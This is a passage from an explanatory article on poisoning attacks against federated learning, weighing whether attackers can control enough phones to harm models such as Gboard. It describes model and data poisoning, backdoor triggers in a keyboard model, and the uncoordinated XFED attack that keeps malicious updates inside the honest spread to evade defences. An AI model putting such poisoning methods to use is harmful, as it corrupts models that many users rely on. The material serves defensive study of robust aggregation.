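# Whether a small fraction of compromised genuine clients limits Byzantine harm in real federated learning deployments

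## Federated learning, malicious clients and the argument in dispute

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates to adjust the shared model, then begins another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method under that name at Google. The intended application was phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private or too large to upload.

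The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. An attacker who controls enough clients can therefore spoil the model for everyone. Researchers dispute how many clients that takes and whether anyone could control that many in a deployment with millions of users. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that a realistic attacker controls at most about one client in a thousand, too few to do much damage. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) objected that an attacker can instead add fake clients, which is cheaper than compromising genuine ones.

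### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects a cohort of n clients from the population of N clients that may take part.
2. The selected clients download the current model, a long list of parameters written θ, together with instructions for training it.
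3. Each client k trains the model on its own data, arrives at slightly different parameters θₖ, and computes its update uₖ = θₖ − θ.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by an aggregation rule A.
5. The server moves the shared model by the combined update, scaled by a learning rate η: new θ = θ + η · A(u₁, …, uₙ).

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, which follows this pattern. A phone checks in only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one window, and the server typically selects a few hundred. The server drops phones that fail to report in time and abandons the round if too few are left.

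Training across user devices in this way is called cross-device federated learning. Avent and colleagues say it typically involves a population of one million to ten billion devices, a cohort of 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. Any one phone will probably take part at most once. The standard example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations.

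In cross-silo training, the clients are two to about a hundred organisations, and normally all of them take part in every round. A group of pharmaceutical companies has used it for drug discovery in a project called MELLODDY. The difference in numbers matters a good deal for security, because one malicious company among 50 is already 2% of the population and is present in every round, whereas one malicious phone among a billion may never enter a cohort. The dispute is mainly about the cross-device case.

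### How the server combines the updates

The simplest aggregation rule is the plain average:

A(u₁, …, uₙ) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

In practice, the server often weights each client's update by the number of examples the client trained on. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, averaging was the only aggregation rule that deployed applications used in 2022.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging gives no protection in the worst case. An attacker who controls one of n clients and knows what the others will send can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. The same method works against any weighted sum that gives the attacker's update a nonzero weight.

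Other rules limit what a single client can do. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that treat each parameter separately. Write uₖⱼ for the j-th number in client k's update and gⱼ for the j-th number in the combined update. The coordinate-wise median is

gⱼ = median(u₁ⱼ, u₂ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ)

For the trimmed mean, the server chooses a fraction β below one half, throws away the largest β·n and the smallest β·n values of each parameter, and averages the rest:

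gⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) · n)

Norm bounding leaves the average in place but limits the length of each update. If ‖uₖ‖ is the Euclidean length of an update and τ a threshold, the server replaces every update by

uₖ / max(1, ‖uₖ‖ / τ)

and then averages. Updates shorter than τ stay as they are; longer ones keep their direction and shrink to length τ. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this as a defence on the reasoning that an attacker who wants to outweigh a whole cohort has to send a very long update.

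Multi-Krum works with whole updates and the distances between them. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so that an update in the middle of a crowd scores low and a remote one scores high. Krum, the original rule of Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring ones. (Some implementations pick them one at a time and recompute the scores after each pick.)

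A small example shows how differently these rules behave. A model has a single parameter and a cohort of five clients. Four honest clients send 8, 10, 11 and 13, and a malicious fifth client sends −1,000.

| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates alone | 10.5 |
| Plain average of all five | −191.6 |
| Norm bounding with a threshold of 20 | 4.4 |
| Median | 10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 9.67 |
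| Multi-Krum with f = 1, keeping four updates | 10.5 |

The plain average moves the model a long way in the wrong direction. The median barely changes, and it stays between 10 and 11 whatever the fifth client sends. With norm bounding, the model still moves in the right direction, but by less than half the proper step. Neither defense holds if the attacker controls a majority of the clients. With three of the five, the attacker can set the median to any value.

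An update of −1,000 is also easy to detect. Real updates have thousands or millions of coordinates, and honest clients' updates differ because their data differ, so a malicious update can look ordinary. Yin and colleagues warn that even a few machines sending moderate values can do significant harm.

The worst-case error that an aggregation rule can guarantee depends on the malicious fraction of the cohort. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case. It shows that no rule can bring this ratio below f / (n − 2f), where f of the n updates are malicious. In a cohort of 1,000, that minimum is about 0.001 with one malicious update, 0.125 with 100 and 2 with 400. The minimum doesn't measure how well any particular attack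 works, but it explains why so much of the argument depends on the attacker's share.

The stronger rules also have practical drawbacks. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs in a cohort of 5,000, while norm bounding checks each update once. The stronger rules also conflict with secure aggregation, an encryption protocol that Google's system can use to protect privacy. It reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot take a median or compute distances between them. Even norm bounding then requires each client to prove that its hidden update is within the norm limit. In 2019 Sun and colleagues still considered efficient proofs of this an open research problem.

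### Kinds of attack and kinds of client

A malicious client is any client that an attacker controls or feeds data to. The technical literature calls such clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for any machine that may send arbitrary messages, whether through a fault or on purpose.

Attackers can corrupt an update in two ways. In data poisoning, they alter the client's training data and let the genuine software compute the update. The classic method is to flip labels, for example by labeling every handwritten 3 as a 6. In model poisoning, they write the update themselves and can give it any values. Model poisoning is the stronger attack, because data poisoning can only produce updates that result from real training on the altered data. It is also harder to carry out on someone else's phone, because the attacker has to break into the device rather than just put bad data on it.

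Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack causes chosen errors on chosen inputs while the model otherwise behaves normally. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant whenever a user types "my favorite restaurant is". Avent and colleagues point out that the two aims overlap, since an attack on a feature that most inputs share is in effect untargeted.

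Researchers disagree about which aim is more worrying. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because they lower overall performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator seldom knows what accuracy the model should have reached. If it could have reached 85% and an attack holds it at 80%, the operator may assume 80% is the best it can do. That seems right for small losses, but the operator tests a model before releasing it and would find a collapse in accuracy hard to miss.

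The distinction at the centre of the dispute is between two ways of getting clients. A compromised client is a genuine participant, with a genuine user's data, that an attacker has taken over or whose data the attacker has altered. A fake client is one that the attacker adds to the population, for instance by running the app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. It holds no genuine user's data. Adding fake clients also enlarges the population, which affects how one counts. If there are G genuine clients, c of them compromised, and the attacker adds a fake ones, the malicious share is

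(c + a) / (G + a)

Cao and Gong express the number of fake clients as a percentage of genuine clients. Their standard setting of 100 fake clients and 1,000 genuine ones is 10% by their count and 9.1% by the one used here, which divides by all clients.

A zombie device, which is a real device that someone has infected and controls remotely, can be either a compromised client or a fake one. Zombies are often rented or sold as part of a botnet. If a zombie phone's owner uses the keyboard app, the phone becomes a compromised client once the attacker tampers with its training. If the attacker instead enrols a zombie in a training population it never belonged to, it is a fake client on real hardware. Published work does not always distinguish the two, and botnets appear in it both as a way to compromise clients and as a source of fake ones.

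### The argument and its premises

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and two at Google, wrote against a habit of the literature. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning usually simulated 50 to 100 clients, had all of them take part in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. For Gboard, 25% would mean an attacker in control of 250 million devices. Their own argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

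1. An attacker gets clients only by compromising genuine ones.
2. The cost of doing so keeps the malicious share at or below about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.
3. At such shares the harm to the model is small.

Hence large deployments with simple defences, such as norm bounding, are safe from untargeted poisoning.

The premises have different kinds of support. The premise that attackers can only compromise genuine clients is largely an assumption. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already keeps out Sybil attacks, in which one party registers many false identities. They think a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should first improve its attestation, the cryptographic check that a request comes from a real, unmodified device and app. The percentages in premise 2 come from surveys of the field, expert discussion at a Google workshop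 and reasoning about what a botnet would cost, not from counts of compromised clients in a running system. For Gboard, the two ceilings would still allow a million and 100,000 compromised devices respectively. Only the claim that the harm is small is supported by experiments, where the harm was small partly because a small cohort drawn from a huge population often contains no malicious client.

The conclusion also excludes backdoors, so it does not establish that federated learning is safe in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a separate argument for cross-silo training, based on contracts, professionally maintained software and the risk of prosecution, because a ceiling of 0.1% of clients would be less than one company out of 50.

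Cao and Gong, at Duke University, reject premise 1. They agree that compromising a large fraction of genuine clients is too expensive, so they in effect accept premise 2 for compromised clients. But if attackers can add emulated phones to the population, the cost of compromising real ones no longer limits the attackers' share, and experiments at 0.01% no longer represent the threat.

They also argue that security concerns the worst case, and that even if every fake client is kept out, a single compromised client that the server happens to select near the end of training can badly damage a model built by plain averaging. This is partly a disagreement about what "robust" should mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues set out to describe likely attacks on real deployments, and they blame worst-case analysis for the unrealistic numbers they criticise. An operator who can test a model before release and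 go back to an earlier version has reason to care more about likely attacks. The objection is also much weaker if the server bounds the length of updates, as the conclusion above assumes it does.

Premise 1 is harder to settle in general. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes a literature split between work that assumes under 1% of clients are compromised and work that assumes more than 10% are fake. The paper, which shares an author, Houmansadr, with the 2022 argument, assigns the two assumptions to different deployments, on the grounds that Gboard and Apple's Siri have protections that keep out large numbers of fake clients, while applications built on third-party software may not. On that reading, premise 1 is true of some systems and false of others, depending on the checks a client must pass before it can join.

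## What it costs to compromise many genuine devices

Premise 2 holds that an attacker who takes over genuine devices gets at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the second limit ten times lower because model poisoning requires breaking into each phone and keeping control of it to send bad updates round after round.

### Where the ceilings come from

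Both figures, 0.1% and 0.01%, appear in a table of parameter ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. They attribute the ranges to surveys and expert discussion, citing Google's 2019 description of its production system, the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and a shared online document from a workshop that Google held in 2020. They give no calculation for either figure. In the text they write "on order of up to" before each figure, which reads like a rough magnitude, but the table gives them as upper limits. Shejwalkar's doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), repeats the table with the same attribution.

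Two of the authors were at Google, and people there probably know more about compromised phones running Gboard than they publish, so the ceilings may well be about right for Gboard. But the ceilings are expert judgement, and outsiders can check them only against prices and infection counts.

### What a given share costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to assemble a large set of malicious phones. An attacker can buy phones at about $25 each and root them, which removes the restrictions that stop an owner from altering the system. They can also pay for access to a large, undetected botnet, or build a new one by compromising a popular app or a software component that many apps include.

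Running the botnet costs money too. It has to evade antimalware scans and the checks that apps use to detect tampered phones. The attacker may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working, because the target app and the training tasks the server sends it change often.

The phones are the only item on this list with a price, so the arithmetic below covers hardware alone.

| Population | Share | Devices | Cost at $25 each |
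|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | $2,500 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 million | 25% | 250,000 | $6.25 million |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 1 billion | 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |

For a budget B, a price p per device and a population N, the share is roughly

B / (p · N)

The share of clients an attacker can compromise is therefore the budget divided by the price per device and the number of clients, so no single percentage can hold for every deployment. For Gboard, 0.01% is a sensible guess at what a few million dollars would buy. Against an app with a million users, $2.5 million buys 100,000 phones, or about 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues count populations from about a thousand clients upwards as cross-device, but their 0.01% limit for model poisoning makes no sense for the smallest of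 these, because one compromised phone in 1,000 is already 0.1%. The price matters just as much. At $1 a device, a figure discussed below under mixed attacks, every sum in the table falls by a factor of 25.

A more basic problem with the $25 price is that a phone the attacker buys was never a genuine participant. It is a fake client on real hardware, and it enlarges the population when it joins. The attacker's share is then B / (p · G + B), where B is the budget, p is the price per phone and G is the number of genuine clients. The larger population hardly matters at a share of 0.01%, but adding $6.25 billion of phones to a billion genuine ones gives the attacker 20% rather than 25%. Reaching 25% takes about 333 million phones and $8.3 billion.

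Adding clients and compromising existing ones are different kinds of attack, and that matters more than the difference in cost. Under premise 1, attackers can't add clients, yet the only price given to support premise 2 is the price of adding them, not of breaking into a stranger's phone. A provider can't refuse phones just for being new, since customers buy new phones every day, but it can refuse rooted phones if its attestation works.

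Unlike hardware costs, engineering costs hardly depend on the number of devices. Suppose a team costs $500,000. In a population of one million, that is 200 times the $2,500 hardware bill for compromising 100 phones, a 0.01% share. An attacker who has paid for the team has little reason to stop there, since expanding to 1% adds only $247,500. High fixed costs deter people from attacking at all, but they do much less to keep a determined attacker's share small. In very large populations, device costs dominate again and can limit that share.

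### Whether the access is worth more elsewhere

Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue from opportunity cost. A team with that much control over other people's phones could instead earn money directly by stealing login credentials, committing ad or bank fraud, or demanding ransoms. If it wanted to spoil what users see, it could change how the app behaves on the phones it controls, imitating a corrupted model without having to corrupt one.

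However, an imitation that changes the app on 100,000 phones affects only those 100,000 users, while a successful attack on the shared model affects everyone who receives it.

Recent figures give a rough idea of the fraud income an attacker would forgo. *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, 2026), from the security laboratory XLab, describes GreedyRat, a botnet of Android TV boxes that sells its victims' internet bandwidth. XLab identified eight accounts that the operators held on bandwidth-trading platforms, and the platforms' statistics showed more than 450,000 active devices on 28 September 2026. One account on one platform earned about 70,000 yuan a month. Extrapolating from that and adding ad fraud and other services, Alex.Turing estimates that total income is on the order of 500,000 yuan a month.

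That works out at a little over one yuan per device per month, or about 16 US cents at seven yuan to the dollar. At this rate, 100,000 devices bring in about $16,000 a month, so a buyer who wanted them for poisoning would not have to pay much to outbid that. The estimate is rough, and a phone with a banking app is presumably worth much more than a TV box, but the figure is still far below $25 a device.

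The operators would not have to give up the income either. GreedyRat runs six to eight bandwidth programs on each device at once, and a poisoning program could in principle run beside them. The operators would instead risk discovery and, with it, the loss of the whole botnet. The opportunity cost includes that risk and the engineers' time, but not the full value of the devices.

The argument also supposes that the attacker wants money from the phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest another motive elsewhere in the same paper: a rival provider might gain from making a competitor's model a few points less accurate. Ad fraud is no substitute for that. (The rival could, of course, spend the $2.5 million on improving its own product.)

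If 10% or more of clients are compromised, they think the plausible attacker is an insider at the company that makes the app. That insider could probably also take control of the training server, and could then change the model without compromising any clients. Research on poisoning normally assumes an honest server, so this case is not part of the dispute.

That covers the app maker's own staff, but not a device manufacturer, who can tamper with every unit it sells and has no access to the servers of other companies' apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that Videostrong Technology, a maker of Android devices, put a backdoor into more than 1.3 million set-top boxes and sold access to criminal groups, who loaded their own malware onto them. Google and its partners shut the botnet down in late October 2026. Such a manufacturer pays nothing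 for its botnet, because customers buy the hardware. If all of those boxes took part in training with a billion clients, the malicious share would be 0.13%, above both ceilings.

### How many devices are already infected

BADBOX 2.0 was a larger recent case than XCPE. According to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), it compromised over 10 million devices through malware that criminals had installed before sale, and they used the devices mainly for ad fraud. Its successor, BADBOX 3.0, appeared the next year. Udinmwen (2026), in *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests*, reported that it ran on cheap streaming devices, some of which arrive infected, and rented out their owners' internet connections. ThreatRoundup's 2026 report also lists low-cost phones and tablets among the infected devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group tied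 at least 10 million further devices to the criminal groups that bought access from Videostrong. These counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

Ten million is 1% of a billion, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning. But an infected device matters to federated learning only if it runs the target app and the server accepts it:

malicious share = infected devices × fraction running the app × fraction passing its checks / N

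With 10 million infected devices and a billion clients, one in a hundred infected devices would have to meet both conditions for the share of compromised clients to reach 0.01%, and one in ten for it to reach 0.1%.

For a phone keyboard, both fractions are probably small. The BADBOX 2.0 devices ran the open-source version of Android, without Google's security protections. Red Hot Cyber, quoting the security company that helped uncover the botnet, described them as tablets, set-top boxes, digital projectors and other cheap hardware, none of it certified for Play Protect, Google's malware scanner. Some of these devices, such as projectors, are rarely used for typing. An app that admits only certified devices would also reject nearly all of this hardware if the certification check works, which the discussion of attestation below examines.

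The share of compromised clients could be very different for another app. A model that recommends programmes and trains on cheap streaming boxes would draw its clients from the same hardware that these botnets infect, so its operator could learn little from a published upper limit on Gboard's share.

GreedyRat's operators can also run a virtual phone inside an infected TV box, and XLab says they offer such phones for fake reviews and account farming. Such a phone has no genuine user behind it, so enrolling it in training would make it a fake client. Infections that can't be used to compromise Gboard's real users may therefore still help an attacker add fake ones.

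Infections are much rarer on ordinary certified phones. SecurityWeek's *Google Introduces Security Transparency Report for Android* reports that Google's own scans found a potentially harmful app on 0.09% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play in 2017, and on 0.08% in 2018. Among devices that also installed apps from elsewhere, the 2017 figure was about 0.82%. *Reading the Android Ecosystem Security Transparency Report* (Paganini, 2018) equates the 0.09% to 1.8 million phones and notes that the rate was much higher on older software, at 0.66% for Android Lollipop, released in 2014, compared with 0.06% for Pie, which was then new.

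The 0.09% figure is probably the best public evidence for the 0.1% ceiling, but it includes devices with any harmful app from any source. One attacker would control only some of those devices, and many harmful apps give no control over another app's training. Both points suggest that the share of devices whose training one attacker could control is below 0.09%.

However, a scan counts only the malware it detects. XLab infers that GreedyRat had been active for at least four years, and security products still hardly recognised it in late 2026. Google's rate also leaves out the devices that the large botnets run on. Google's *Android ecosystem security* now covers only devices that carry Google's licensed services and have Play Protect switched on, and it counts only harmful apps from Google Play. The botnet counts and the harmful-app rates therefore describe two largely separate groups of devices,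 and which one applies to an operator depends on what its clients run on.

For certified phones, the scanning also supports the claim that a botnet is expensive to keep. In 2018, Google reported that Play Protect scanned 50 billion apps a day. By February 2026, Google reported more than 350 billion a day and said the scanner had identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in the previous year. An attacker would have to evade these scans for an entire training run to hold 100,000 certified phones throughout it.

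Malware that spreads without regard to which apps people use will infect roughly the same fraction of every app's users. If that fraction were 0.09%, an app with a million users would have about 900 infected clients, and Gboard would have about 900,000. A small user base therefore doesn't help this kind of attacker, although it does help one who buys phones. To reach even 900 users of one small app, the attacker has to infect phones across the whole population.

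### Malware that acts without coordination

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, think attackers could compromise a much larger share of clients, although they start from the same objection to botnets as Shejwalkar and colleagues. Earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of clients to be malicious, and those clients had to exchange information to agree on a common harmful update. With a million participants, an attacker would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact with one another and hidden from firewalls, which Mouri and colleagues consider impractical. They are also sceptical of fake clients, because these have to get past a provider's verification.

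Their alternative requires no coordination. In a scenario they call hypothetical, malware spreads silently among Android phones and corrupts the updates of an app such as Gboard on each phone separately. They believe this is a more realistic way to compromise a significant share of clients than adding fake ones.

XFED, an attack built for this setting, uses only information available to a single client. The client computes its honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how far the shared model has moved between recent rounds, so that the result stays within the normal spread of honest updates. The attack requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of other clients' data.

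Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets. Most tests used 30 to 200 clients, all of which took part in every round. Two cross-device tests used 10,000 and 50,000 clients, with 1% selected per round. The malicious share ranged from 1% to 30%, with a default of 20%. The table gives results for the version of XFED they recommend, with 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and a model that sorts customers into 100 classes by what they buy.

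| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Median | 72.4 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 74.0 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 74.8 | 40.2 |
| Clipped-Clustering | 74.9 | 70.8 |
| FLTrust | 74.2 | 2.9 |

Clipped-Clustering shortens long updates, sorts all updates into two groups and averages the larger group. FLTrust, the only consistently effective defence, computes its own update from a small clean dataset that only the server holds, and gives more weight to client updates that resemble it. With only 5% of clients malicious, XFED caused a 22.5-point drop in the same setting against SignGuard, which filters updates by the pattern of their positive and negative values.

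So clients that never communicate can do severe damage when there are enough of them, which strengthens the case against the older defences. This doesn't contradict the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the smallest share that Mouri and colleagues tested is 1%, ten times the ceiling for data poisoning and a hundred times the one for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues also didn't test norm bounding by itself, the defence the 2022 argument relies on. The closest defence they tested, Clipped-Clustering, failed at 20%, which gives some reason to doubt that limiting the length of updates would be enough at that share.

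It is also unclear whether the attack would work at Gboard's scale. XFED compares successive versions of the shared model, and Mouri and colleagues assume that a compromised client receives them. In their test with 10,000 clients and 500 rounds, the server selected each client about five times on average. In a population of a billion, a phone will probably take part once at most, so it would have no successive versions to compare.

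*XFED* does not measure whether an attacker could compromise these shares of clients. It cites well-known malware, including the Android families Triada and Joker, as evidence that hidden and selective tampering happens, but it reports no infection rates for that malware, and its 20% is a simulation setting. Attacking without coordination removes the need for compromised clients to communicate, but it makes infecting phones and hiding from scanners no easier.

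Communication may not have been the main obstacle anyway. GreedyRat's operators ran hundreds of thousands of devices from central servers, apparently for years, before anyone interfered. A central server also lets an attacker send out a new version of the malware when the target app changes, which is impossible if the malware contacts nothing outside its own phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues named this upkeep as one of the main expenses. For Gboard, a 20% share would mean 200 million infected phones, about 20 times the number of devices in BADBOX 2.0.

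## How often a small malicious share enters a training round

Premise 3, that small shares do little harm, rests partly on Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that many rounds include no compromised clients when less than 1% of clients are compromised. The number of such rounds depends on the cohort size.

If a share M of the population is malicious, each place in the cohort goes to an honest client with probability 1 − M. All n places go to honest clients with probability of about (1 − M)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one malicious client is

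1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

| Malicious share | Cohort of 50 | Cohort of 500 | Cohort of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training rounds with 25 to 50 clients. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, their upper limit for model poisoning, an attacker appears in one out of 200 rounds of 50 clients. But they put production rounds at up to 5,000 clients. At that size, an attacker appears in 39% of rounds if 0.01% of clients are compromised, and in all but about one round in 150 if 0.1% are.

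Google's cohorts have also grown, from a few hundred phones per round in 2019 to at least 6,500 in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted large cohorts so that they could add more privacy noise without losing accuracy. If an attacker controls 0.01% of phones, at least one compromised phone appears in 48% of rounds of 6,500.

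Even when cohorts are small, malicious clients are almost certain to be selected at least once over a long training run. A run of 3,000 rounds with 50 clients per round involves 150,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about 15 of those selections will be malicious clients, and the chance that none will be is about one in three million.

### Plain averaging and norm bounding

The harm one malicious client can do in a round depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that one selected client is enough to ruin the model when their attack multiplies its harmful update by a number as large as 10²⁰. Larger cohorts increase this risk because each round is more likely to include a malicious client.

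Plain averaging is still common. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, list 14 software platforms for federated learning, and only three of them offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. (Several of the 14 are simulators for research, so the list doesn't show what deployed applications use.)

Norm bounding removes this dependence on cohort size. If the server shortens every update to at most τ, then k malicious clients in a cohort of n can contribute at most

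k · τ / n

to the average. The expected number of malicious clients is M · n, so the expected push is at most M · τ, whatever the size of the cohort. At a share of 0.01%, a malicious client in a cohort of 50 pushes the model by up to τ/50, but this happens in one round out of 200. In a cohort of 5,000 it happens in two rounds out of five, and each malicious client pushes by at most τ/5,000. Both come to 0.0001τ per round on average.

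At a 10% share, the limit is 0.1τ per round, a thousand times the limit at 0.01%. If every malicious update pointed the same way and honest training corrected nothing, 3,000 rounds would add up to 300τ at a 10% share, but only 0.3τ at 0.01%, which is less than the maximum length of one permitted update. This reasoning fits experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which varying the cohort size at a 1% share made no noticeable difference except for model poisoning under plain averaging.

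The limit applies to distance, though, and 10% of the clients can have much more than 10% of the influence, because honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel each other, while malicious clients can all push the same way. If the honest updates average to a vector of length τ/9, a malicious share of 10% can cancel it completely. A share of 0.01% could do that only if the length were about τ/10,000.

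Weighting updates by the number of training examples can also raise the limit. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's production system, which weights updates this way and has to rely on each client to report its own count. An attacker who overstates this count gets more than k/n of the weight, unless the server caps the weights.

The server also has to enforce the threshold itself. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues give for Gboard, each phone shortens its own update before sending it. This step is meant to protect privacy, which only requires honest phones to comply. An attacker who only poisons the training data leaves the step in place, but one who has taken over the training software can skip it. The server could check each update's length if it received the updates individually. Under secure aggregation, which Google used for two of these models, it would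 need the proofs of length described earlier.

If clipping holds, one malicious phone has very little effect at Gboard's scale. Google adds random noise to the summed updates for privacy. In a training run for British English, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation seven times the clipping threshold, while a single clipped update can change the whole sum by at most that threshold. This comparison slightly overstates the protection, because random noise tends to cancel over many rounds and a persistent attacker's updates do not.

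### Rules that tolerate a limited number of malicious clients

The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lose their guarantees when a cohort contains more malicious clients than the rule tolerates. A trimmed mean that discards five values at each end can cope with five malicious clients, and the median fails completely once they are a majority. The number in a cohort follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of more than b malicious clients is the sum, over every i from b + 1 to n, of

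C(n, i) · Mⁱ · (1 − M)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i clients from n. For a cohort of 50, this gives:

| Malicious share | More than 5 of 50 | More than 10 of 50 | At least 25 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 0.001% | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 38% | 0.9% | under 1 in a billion |
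| 20% | 95% | 42% | 0.0002% |

Rounds with more attackers than the server's defence is set to tolerate practically never happen at the malicious shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. At a 10% share, they are a serious risk if the server has left little margin, and the risk builds up over time. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) give the chance of at least one such round among W independent rounds as 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ, where P is the chance in a single round. A chance of 0.9% per round becomes 99% over 500 rounds. They stress that such a round removes the defence's guarantee but does not necessarily damage the model, because the damage also depends on what the attackers send.

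Larger cohorts help when the aggregation rule tolerates a fixed share of malicious clients, although they hurt under plain averaging. If 10% of clients are malicious, a rule that tolerates up to 20% fails in 0.9% of cohorts of 50 but in fewer than one in a billion cohorts of 500.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large a cohort has to be. For training to succeed with probability p over T rounds, the malicious clients must never exceed the tolerated number in any of them. The server can choose a tolerance below one half that meets this condition if the cohort has at least

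2 · ln(4T / (1 − p)) / ln(1 / (4M(1 − M))) + 2

clients, with the fraction rounded up. For 3,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, this comes to 8 clients at a share of 0.1%, 30 at 10%, 65 at 20% and 688 at 40%. They also proved that no cohort smaller than this by more than a constant factor is enough. In a test on images of handwritten characters, with 30 malicious clients out of 150 and 500 rounds, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives 57 for that case, so it errs on the safe side.

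Production cohorts of hundreds or thousands of clients are well above these minimums, even at a malicious share of 10%. Bad luck in sampling is therefore mainly a problem for small cohorts, including those in many simulations.

Small cohorts also require the server to tolerate a much larger malicious share than the population contains. If 10% of the population is malicious and each cohort has 50 clients, the server has to allow for 17 malicious clients, or 34% of the cohort, to have a 99% chance of staying within that limit for all 3,000 rounds. With cohorts of 5,000, about 12% is enough. Allouah and colleagues' bound on the final error includes a term that is proportional to the tolerated fraction and does not shrink with more rounds of training. Larger cohorts reduce that term only up to a point. In their example with 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, sampling about a fifth of the clients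 already brings the error to the best achievable order of magnitude.

Others have tried to make training survive rounds with a malicious majority. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) have clients send the change in their gradient since the previous step, and limit its length in proportion to how far the model has just moved. Even a cohort made up entirely of attackers can then do only limited damage. Like norm bounding, this limit does not depend on an honest majority. But the method occasionally needs gradients computed on clients' full datasets, which Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, consider too inefficient for deep learning.

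Otsuka and colleagues instead have the server keep the latest contribution from every client and combine the stored contributions with the new ones. The aggregation rule then always applies to contributions from all clients, of whom attackers are a minority. They report that this worked with 20% of clients malicious and 10% taking part in each round, where existing methods failed.

A method that stores each client's contribution would be hard to use for a phone keyboard. Gboard's smallest language models have 2.4 million parameters, or about 10 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and the largest population that Xu and colleagues report is 16.6 million phones. Storing one contribution per phone would take about 160 terabytes. The server would also have to recognise each phone when it returned, but Bonawitz and colleagues designed Google's system to let phones take part anonymously.

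### Two calculations about small simulations

Chen and colleagues use similar probabilities to argue that earlier research exaggerates what attackers can do. Random selection makes it doubtful that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round, or that an attack runs for several rounds in a row, as many papers assume.

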